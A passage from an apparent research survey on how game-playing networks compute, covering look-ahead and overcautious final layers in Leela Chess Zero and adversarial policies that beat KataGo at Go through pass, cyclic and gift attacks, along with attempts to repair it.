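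The network judged ladders much less accurately when the chase on the board was shorter or longer than the two lengths in the experiment. This may be because players rarely play ladders out, so long ones seldom appear in training games. A person who reads a ladder to its end does not have this difficulty. The evidence suggests that the network learned a quick check for stones in the path, separately for each direction, and that the check works best on familiar ladders. This check is mostly unexplained, since the 154 earlier components that seemed to matter accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect.

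### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

The best evidence that a network computes later moves comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer transformer. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads, 24 in each layer, carry information between squares. Researchers can therefore check what the network stores at a square and where that information goes.

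They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line. Each line has at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. In one example, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4.

The researchers discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that the full network got wrong, because they would not know which line of play to look for in its computation. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. They also used the weaker network to choose the altered positions, requiring each alteration to change the full network's preferred move while hardly affecting the weaker network.

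If the network works out the follow-up before it chooses a move, then disrupting what it stores about the follow-up should make it less likely to choose correctly. Jenner and colleagues measured this effect in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. When they patched layer 10 at the square where the follow-up lands, the log odds fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

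For comparison, patching the most damaging of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle caused an average drop of only 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%. In early layers, patching did the most damage at the square that differed between the two positions. The square of the follow-up move became important in the middle layers, and the square of the immediate move mattered most in the late ones.

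One attention head in layer 12 helps explain this last shift. It often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the square of the immediate move. A single number, one of about 1.5 million like it in the network, controls the strength of that link. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

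Other heads follow the way pieces move. The researchers inspected the network and found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads could help the network compute what a piece would attack from its new square. In the example, rook heads could detect that a rook on h4 would give check. To test this on puzzles with longer lines, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the follow-up's square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

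The researchers also trained a probe to predict the follow-up from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

Together, these results are hard to explain if the network solves puzzles using only rules about the current position. But they do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play, because the filter deliberately kept the positions where look-ahead was most likely. The filter also favoured sacrifices, with the opponent's reply capturing the piece that just moved in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

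Patching the square of the opponent's reply did not have a similar effect, which is also odd, because a player who calculates a line has to consider the reply. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's own move look any worse.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines

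In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to longer lines and to positions with two promising moves. Cruz looked in the same network for signs of the fifth and seventh moves of a line, again counting both sides' moves. The seventh is the player's fourth move, counting the one they are about to make as the first.

Patching the fifth move's square affected the network's choice of first move in most groups of puzzles, but the effect ranged from strong to barely noticeable. For the seventh move the effects were small, and in one group a probe predicted its square only slightly better from the trained network than from an untrained one. The network's lookahead therefore appears to end at about the seventh move.

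The effect depends heavily on which of the three moves land on the same square. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move goes elsewhere. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head stands out. The layer 12 head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in that layer is more active in lines that don't.

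But the head can work at more than one point in a line of moves. When the capture pattern occurs two moves later, the head can carry information from the fifth move's square directly back to the first move's square. The network therefore seems to use the same mechanism at different depths. This explanation does not fit some groups of puzzles, and it fits the seventh move only loosely.

Jenner and colleagues followed one line per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how both lines would continue. Only 609 met all the conditions.

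In these positions, patching the follow-up's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, much as a player who found a flaw in one plan would switch to the other. However, the detailed results come from small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, and the effects were weaker than in puzzles with one line. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines, but leaves open whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

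### Solutions that the last layers discard

A network that looks ahead successfully might still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues investigated this in the same Leela network, in a paper that first appeared in August 2025 and that they revised in 2026. They used the logit lens, a technique that shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. It works as follows:

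1. Run the position through the network up to the chosen layer.
2. Set the contributions of all later layers to zero.
3. Pass the result to the network's usual output stage, which turns it into a probability for each legal move.

Repeating this at every layer gives a series of policies. The researchers had these policies play one another to check that they were meaningful. With layers numbered from 0 to 14, the policy from layer 5 had a rating of 993, the one from layer 11 had 1,117 and the one from layer 13 had 1,670. The full network had a rating of 2,268. Much of its strength therefore appears in the last few layers.

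Until about layer 12, each layer's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking, so the network does not move steadily towards its final choice. In one puzzle, early layers ranked captures highest, layer 9 ranked a queen check highest, and layer 12 ranked highest a move that brought a rook into the attack. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in later layers.

In other puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first at some layer, but a later layer ranks another move higher. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them using Jenner and colleagues' criteria, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the network to find each of the player's remaining moves once the earlier moves had been played. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks.

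#### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, White can capture on g7 with a rook, giving check. After Black takes the rook, White captures the black queen on h4. The table shows how the probabilities of three moves change.

| Layer | Rook takes on g7 (correct) | Queen takes on a7 | King to f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 2.9% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 53.0% | 27.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 52.4% | 0.3% |
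| 5 | 63.7% | 33.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 80.7% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| 13 | 50.8% | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Final output | 31.6% | 0.3% | 53.0% |

Before the first layer, the network gives a pawn advance the highest probability, at 59%. The rook capture then ranks first at every layer except layer 1, until a king move replaces it at the last layer. The king move is a serious mistake. Stockfish puts White about six pawns ahead after the rook capture and two and a half pawns behind after the king move.

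When applied to the resulting positions, the value network gives White a 99.5% chance of winning after the rook capture and 0.9% after the king move. A search only one move deep would therefore have been enough to correct the policy.

The follow-up's square becomes important only in the middle layers, so the early preference doesn't show that the network had worked out the whole combination by layer 0. A simpler explanation is that the early layers favor captures, and White has only two. The same doubt applies to many forgotten puzzles. Of their correct moves, 77.9% are captures and 76.9% are checks, so a crude preference for forcing moves would pick out many of them without any look-ahead.

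#### Whether the network still looks ahead

Sandmann and colleagues addressed this doubt by running Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles, and got similar results. The follow-up's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and a probe predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

The head in layer 12 played the same role. In one mate-in-two position, the winning queen sacrifice had a probability of 88% at layer 12 but only 5.8% in the final output. Cutting the head's link from the square of the follow-up move reduced the final probability to 1.0%, so even the original 5.8% depended partly on look-ahead.

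The researchers also selected puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. In the other 70%, the move stayed first, so other routes for the same information, or simpler preferences, must have been enough to keep it there. Look-ahead clearly contributes to the solutions in the middle layers, but this test does not show that it produces all of them.

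#### A preference for safe moves

Of the puzzles whose solutions the network discards, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the correct one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers put too much weight on safety, and their comparison of each layer's preferred moves with Stockfish's concepts supports this. Early and middle layers tend to prioritise attacking the opponent's king and creating threats, while later layers put more weight on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

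To test whether this preference causes the mistakes, the researchers used steering. They used ordinary positions to calculate how a layer's activations would have to change for the network to give more weight to a concept such as the opponent's threats. Then they added or subtracted a fixed amount of that change in every position and let the remaining layers run.

The best setting reduced the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the final layer. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network's success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

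This is good evidence that excessive caution contributes to the mistakes. It is weaker evidence that steering only uncovers solutions the network had already found, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive should help whether or not it had already found the solution. The researchers also have not identified the exact mechanism behind the caution.

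The caution is useful outside these puzzles. The full network is about 600 rating points stronger than the policy read from layer 13, so the final layer improves play overall.

#### What training would have rewarded

The network might have learned these mistakes because its training rewarded them. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles with its original settings. They compared the share of visits the search gave each move, which the network is trained to match, with the network's output. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

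Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, but they probably never came up. A preference for safety probably works well in the positions the network trained on, and the network also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong. That makes the preference a narrow pattern, even though people can easily recognise and describe it.

Search can correct the error during a game, because the value network evaluates the position after the sacrifice as winning. But the final layer gives the correct move a low probability, so the search takes more visits to find it than it would with the policy from layer 13. In puzzles that the network already solves, the final layer makes the search more efficient.

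### Taking a whole network apart

The studies of look-ahead began with a specific idea about what the network should contain. Lin and colleagues took a broader approach in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), trying to break down the computation in every layer of a newer Leela network into parts that people could examine.

A single activation in a network usually responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained replacements for both the attention heads and the layers that process each square separately. The replacements had to imitate each layer's output using a large collection of features, with only a few active at a time, which makes each feature more likely to stand for one recognisable thing.

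Three chess players, with ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored samples of the network's features and original units from 1 to 5 for how consistently each responded to the same kind of situation. Features from the layers that process squares separately averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the original units. The players also rated how complex the features were. These ratings averaged 2.25 and 2.54, so most of the features were probably fairly simple.

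The researchers then wrote rules describing what some features detect and tested those rules on real positions. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that the rule correctly describes. Recall is the share of cases covered by the rule in which the feature is active.

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
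| Squares an opposing rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook could give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A threat of mate in one by the opposing queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The rules work very well for pieces and their movements and less well for tactics. Low recall may mean that the network splits a concept among several features, each responding to only some of the cases, such as certain kinds of mate threat. The researchers selected these features because they could interpret them, so the table does not show how interpretable a typical feature is.

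#### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues used the features to examine a position in which White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen capture. Such a failure is unusual, since Leela's released network rarely missed a mate in one in Miłosz and colleagues' tests.

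The network uses relevant facts about the position. The mate works because a bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7 and a black rook on f7 does not defend that square. Three features carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting those links lowered the probability the network gave the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%, and pushing strongly against the features lowered it to 0.7%. When the researchers copied the signal for the rook's defence onto h7, as though the rook protected that square, the probability fell to 9.3%.

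White's own pawn on g2 lowered the probability of the mate, although the pawn plays no part in the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving it on the board but switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

The researchers think the pawn leads the network to give too much weight to defence and overlook an immediate win, which fits Sandmann and colleagues' finding about safety. The pawn's effect is clear, but the evidence for the intermediate steps in this explanation is weaker. For instance, when the researchers copied the network's signal for a rook or queen threat from g2 to g7, the probability of the pawn capture fell only from 35.8% to 32.6%.

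### One general method or many specialised ones

"Look-ahead" could mean tree search, a general method that works for any legal sequence of moves. It could also mean a collection of special routines that a network has learned for common situations, such as a sacrifice on one square followed by mate on another. Either would make future moves important in a patching experiment.

The evidence suggests that Leela Chess Zero does something between looking ahead and applying rules of thumb. The attention head in layer 12 works at several look-ahead depths, which suggests a reusable routine. But its importance depends on where the opponent captures and whether the line ends in mate, and different heads handle the movements of different pieces. A fully general method would not depend on such patterns, and nobody has shown that the network constructs the positions that would arise along a line, as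 a tree search does.

Lin and colleagues identified the 100 features that most affected each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two moves shared 7% of the combined set, and only 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Features chosen at random would overlap by about 0.2%. The network therefore appears to assess candidate moves largely in parallel. It may still use the same method for each move, because that method could involve different features for moves to different squares.

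Planning also appears in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) that identified planning circuits and showed that the circuits affect the network's output. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a recurrent network, which can run the same layers repeatedly. Leela's transformer has a fixed 15 layers, so it has less room to repeat a procedure.

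Othello-GPT is often cited as evidence for rules of thumb. This network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, and researchers found that it keeps track of the board. On one reading, it does so with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many small rules that each cover some situations, instead of a general procedure for updating the board. Leela's task is different because it receives the board as input. But in either network, finding correct information does not show whether a general method produced it.

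Leela Chess Zero uses both look-ahead and rules of thumb. In difficult tactical positions, the network computes some future moves, usually not far ahead and most clearly after sacrifices. It combines the result with learned preferences about captures, checks and safety, which sometimes override a correct calculation.

Most of the computation remains unexplained. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 78 piece-movement heads and one that carries information back from future moves, but they did not work out the full procedure that connects them. Lin and colleagues tested rules for 21 features, although a single layer has more than 16,000. Many of the others may have simple meanings that nobody has checked yet, but the researchers also found some they could not interpret.

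## What losing to weak opponents shows about Go programs

Researchers found Leela Chess Zero's excessive caution by sorting through chess puzzles. Another way to find a program's mistakes is to train an adversarial policy, a player that learns to beat that particular program and need not play well against other opponents. In Go, adversarial policies have won most of their games against KataGo while losing to beginners.

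### Training an opponent for KataGo alone

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary with much the same procedure that had produced KataGo, except that it played against a copy of KataGo whose weights never changed. The adversary trained only on positions where it was its own turn to move, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

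The researchers also had to change the adversary's search so that it predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's policy network, rather than its own as in self-play. They had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone can do because the program is open source, but the adversary did not use the network's weights.

A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has trouble learning how to win. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against an early version of KataGo that played without search. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a stronger version. Once it could beat the strongest network of the time, from 2022, they gradually increased that network's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. Training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, just under 14% of the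 computation used to train KataGo's network.

The finished adversary, using 600 visits per move, won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network alone. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. In matches of 50 games each, it won 82% against KataGo with one million visits and 72% against KataGo with ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

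Yet the adversary is a weak Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 points with White. In a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Its search assumed its human opponents would play like KataGo, which may have made it lose some games. But since it beats KataGo and loses to novices, it must be exploiting something specific to KataGo rather than winning through general skill.

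### The pass attack

The team's earliest adversary used a simpler trick. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was in control and could have captured them. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too.

Human players would normally remove the scattered stones as dead before counting, and KataGo would win easily. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, however, stones count as alive unless a player has captured them, and an area with stones of both colours belongs to nobody. KataGo therefore got no points for most of the board. In 247 of 250 games, its network passed and lost. After its last move before passing, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo then passed and lost by 86.

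Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that this adversary wins only because of an unusual scoring rule and would lose under realistic scoring. The objection is fair if the question is whether KataGo understands Go as people play it. But KataGo had trained under this rule, so its value network should have estimated the score correctly.

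The pass attack is shallow. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo's network, and the attack stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. A new adversary trained against this protected version learned the cyclic attack, which produced the win rates above.

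### A cyclic game, stage by stage

The cyclic attack wins by capturing a large group, so it doesn't depend on how the players count dead stones. The group is a chain of KataGo's stones that forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones. If the adversary also surrounds the ring from outside and fills its last liberty, the whole ring comes off the board.

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

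1. **Opening.** The adversary plays poor moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is above 90%, and a strong human would also be well ahead in its place.
2. **Bait.** At move 20, the adversary begins to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to KataGo.
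3. **Ring and encirclement.** From move 74, the adversary uses its "dead" stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left. Over more than 100 moves, it leads KataGo into forming a ring and slowly closes in around it. KataGo leaves many of these moves unanswered, perhaps because it is already so strong in the area.
4. **Last chance.** Until move 189, KataGo can save the ring with a straightforward move and win by a huge margin. The analyst thought that someone who had played for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere.
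5. **Collapse.** After move 189, the ring can't escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way to recover.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates for the same games are less confident and change more slowly.

The expert also studied ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, the adversary had built a ring or come within one stone of completing one. In four, it missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, but usually with moves that would also make sense as routine tidying up by a player far ahead. So KataGo may have won some of these games without detecting the danger.

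### What more search can fix

The expert picked ten games that KataGo lost and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a wrong move in all ten positions. It found a correct move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

These positions came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. Further training against more search taught it to set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance came on average about 6.4 moves before the capture in games against the weaker search settings, and about 8.4 moves before it in games that the final adversary won against ten million visits. When the researchers took five positions from defeats with one million visits and gave KataGo a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

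More search helps so little because the search relies on a value network that rates the ring as safe until the capture is very close. Lines where KataGo defends the ring therefore score no better than lines where it takes a few points elsewhere. The search can detect the difference only by following the right line almost to the capture, but it gives few visits to moves that seem to gain nothing.

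### Whether the network miscounts around a loop

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested a reason for these mistakes. KataGo's networks at the time, like AlphaGo Zero's, consisted of local filters. Such a network could judge how safe a long chain of stones is by passing running totals of liberties from stone to stone. For instance, if there are three liberties to the east of a stone and two next to it, the network passes a total of five to the west.

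This works as long as the chain doesn't loop, because the count from each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the total can travel all the way around and be added again. The network might then count twelve or more liberties for a ring that has six, and so fail to defend it.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea with pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The changes hardly affected the score, the safety of the groups or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently.

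The researchers then compared the network's activations on the complete and the broken ring, and found that a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. The same channels changed when KataGo's developers trained the network on ring positions. The channels did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was broken on both boards.

This is good evidence that the closed loop matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice. The researchers compared activations without altering them, and they point out that the error may begin in earlier layers. KataGo receives liberty counts as input, but these evidently don't prevent the error.

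The adversary's training history also suggests that the problem is broader than rings. About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was winning when KataGo played without search. It did this by capturing large groups with few liberties, most of which were not rings. This attack failed once KataGo used a moderate amount of search. So the network seems to misjudge several kinds of large groups, and search seems to help least with rings.

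In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether local filters cause these losses. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can carry information between any two parts of the board in a single layer. The program won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it has 32,768 visits.

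The transformer was vulnerable too. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer had 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games even at 65,536 visits, so local filters can't be the whole explanation. The transformer might still double count liberties if it learned to add them up step by step. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because playing an equally strong opponent that chooses moves in the same way does little to push a program into unusual positions.

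### The attack in human hands and against other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. With nine stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, and Shin Jinseo received only two in his 2026 match against KataGo.

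Pelrine also beat KataGo when it used 100,000 visits per move. By move 36 he had placed the stones that would end up inside the ring. At move 95 he reached a position where completing the ring was KataGo's best move, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210.

Pelrine learned the attack and adapted it to each game, which shows that it is a strategy and not a memorised sequence of moves that happens to confuse one network. The attack is also one of the clearest cases of a program discovering something about Go that people could understand and use, although the discovery was a fault in another program.

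The attack also works against other programs, though less often when the adversary plays it. Without any training against them, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. These rates are low partly because the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand with the same strategy, and other people have used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Separately trained programs therefore share the fault, which an accident in KataGo's training would not explain.

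### Stones that should not matter

Lan and colleagues looked for mistakes without training an opponent. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that already belonged to one side. Then they checked whether the program switched from a good move to an obviously bad one.

They used a stronger program with 800 visits to decide whether a stone was irrelevant. Adding the stone had to leave this program's estimate of the winner almost unchanged, as if the player had passed. When they added two stones, one black and one white, each had to meet the condition separately. They also made the stronger program consider the move that had been best on the original board, in case the added stones misled it too.

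In one example, Black can kill a large white group by playing near the bottom edge. After the researchers add two stones at distant points on the edges, KataGo with 50 visits instead saves four of its own stones and lets the white group live.

By adding two stones, the method fooled policy and value networks without search in more than 90% of cases, and KataGo with 50 visits in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games tested. Amateur players agreed that the program's move was clearly inferior in 90% of the examples they checked.

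Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who could choose the opponent's moves would have much easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. They also object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because KataGo's network takes recent moves as input, and these include a pointless move that KataGo appears to have played.

The objection about recent moves is more serious for the question of what the network has learned, because the network may be reacting to the strange history and not to the stone. Neither would make a person forget how to kill a group, so the result still suggests that KataGo's judgement of a local fight depends on things that have no bearing on it. But the evidence comes from play with little or no search, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that more search generally makes the attack harder.

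Wang and colleagues also built a test position by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by connecting them all, which traps a large white group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect those two immediately. This rule is simple, but Black has to follow it for many moves without a mistake. When KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the games as Black.

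### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. He spent hours selecting them by hand and included examples of the same group with different numbers of liberties. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did.

This soon stopped the original adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games against KataGo playing with only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it began to win again. It still won by capturing rings, but now built them along the side of the board instead of in the corner.

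A new adversary trained by Tseng and colleagues won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It won 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the project by the research institute FAR.AI. KataGo's developers then added positions from this attack to the program's training. Another adversary, which builds larger and longer rings, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

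The team also found an attack that doesn't use rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions makes the recapture illegal, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but far fewer when KataGo searched more.

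Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained a copy of KataGo that played the latest adversary in 18% of its games, then trained the adversary to beat that copy. With at least 16 visits, each copy usually beat the adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last copy when the copy used 65,536 visits. A separate adversary from outside these rounds also learned to capture rings. The researchers named it after atari, the Go term for having one liberty left, because it leaves many stones in that state.

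| Program under attack | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
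| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | Gift | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
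| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows do not rank the defences, because the adversaries differ in how long they trained and what they trained against. The May 2024 network had more training on rings than the December 2023 network, but it faced a different adversary and lost more often at 65,536 visits. The safer conclusion is that the defences made attacks require more compute and made them more sensitive to search, but none stopped a newly trained adversary. A hybrid of local filters and transformer layers from other researchers, cited by Tseng and colleagues, did better on ring positions than a similar network without the transformer layers but remained vulnerable.

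The KataGo project's training page dates the first official release with transformer networks to 29 July 2026. In late August the project announced that its self-play would switch to them, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. The attacks in the table date from 2022 to 2024, so they do not show how these networks would do. The vision transformer's losses are a reason not to expect the new design to solve the problem by itself. KataGo's ratings do not show whether it does, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to attack one another in this way.

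### A missing concept or missing examples

These results may mean that KataGo has no general idea of a living group. People who know that a group without two eyes dies when it runs out of liberties can apply this to a ring the first time they see one. KataGo trained on many rings and still lost to new ones. Every adversary in the nine rounds of training attacked a ring, and the attacks differed mainly in the ring's size and position and the stones around and inside it. These differences are subtle to people and don't make the ring harder for them to defend. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the networks learned about one variation did not carry over smoothly to others.

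On the other reading, KataGo has learned a sound concept of a living group, but the concept fails in positions that self-play hardly ever produces, and more training can fix this. Breaking the ring with a single stone is often enough to change a bad evaluation, so the network can judge very similar positions correctly. Training with ring positions in fewer than one game in a thousand was enough to stop the original adversary. New attacks also took more computation to train. Wang and colleagues guess, from a rough reading of their training curve, that an adversary would need about 10,000 processor-days to win 90% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, several times what the original adversary needed. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely.

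Researchers could decide between these readings by training a network on some kinds of ring and testing it on others. The nine rounds come close to such a test, and they favour the first reading, because each copy of KataGo handled the rings it had trained on and usually lost to the next variation. But an adversary searches for new rings that the network misjudges rather than picking them at random, so a network could judge most unfamiliar rings correctly and still lose most of its games. Win rates against an adversary therefore exaggerate how badly the network generalises.

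The evidence fits something between an interpretable strategy and a narrow pattern. KataGo seems to have learned a way of judging groups that works extremely well on ordinary shapes, and training on ring-shaped groups extends it a few shapes at a time. This method is narrower than the human concept of a group, but more accurate than human judgement in normal play.

A defender of KataGo could answer that a hard enough search would find errors in any player. Go is too complex for perfect play, and Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo was bound to have weak spots. The adversary could also play an enormous number of games against a player that never learned from its defeats, an advantage no human opponent gets. Nobody has tested a human champion under those conditions.

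This shows that finding some exploit would not have been surprising, but it doesn't explain the kind of exploit the researchers found. When a top player loses to a well-prepared opponent, usually only another strong player can understand the mistake. KataGo's mistake loses it the whole game, yet a near-beginner could avoid it, and KataGo often makes it even with an hour to calculate each move. Such a basic error in such a strong player suggests that KataGo doesn't judge groups by the simple principle that people use.

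The comparison is less fair for learning from defeat, because KataGo's weights stay fixed while it plays. It can lose the same way in every game, whereas novices can defend against the attack once someone explains it to them. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while attackers are still looking for a weakness, which would give it some chance to adapt too.

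## How the programs fare where the correct answer is known

An adversary's win rate shows that a program can make serious mistakes, but not how often it makes them when its opponent isn't trying to exploit its weaknesses. Ordinary matches don't measure this either, because they only compare one player with another. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero lost eight of its 100 shogi games against the program Elmo. That score could have come from two programs that played almost perfectly or from two that kept missing the same winning moves.

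Researchers can count a program's errors only in positions where they know the best move. A group at the University of Alberta (2024) points out that no human or computer knows perfect play in the opening and middle game of chess and Go. But exact answers exist for some endgames and for all of a few simpler games.

### Leela Chess Zero and endgame tablebases

A tablebase lists the correct result of every chess position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it backwards from the final positions, marking each earlier position as a win, loss or draw according to where its moves lead. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that chess engines can handle any position but usually can't guarantee that a move is correct, whereas a tablebase gives perfect play by lookup. Free tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, according to revoof's Lichess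 announcement *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

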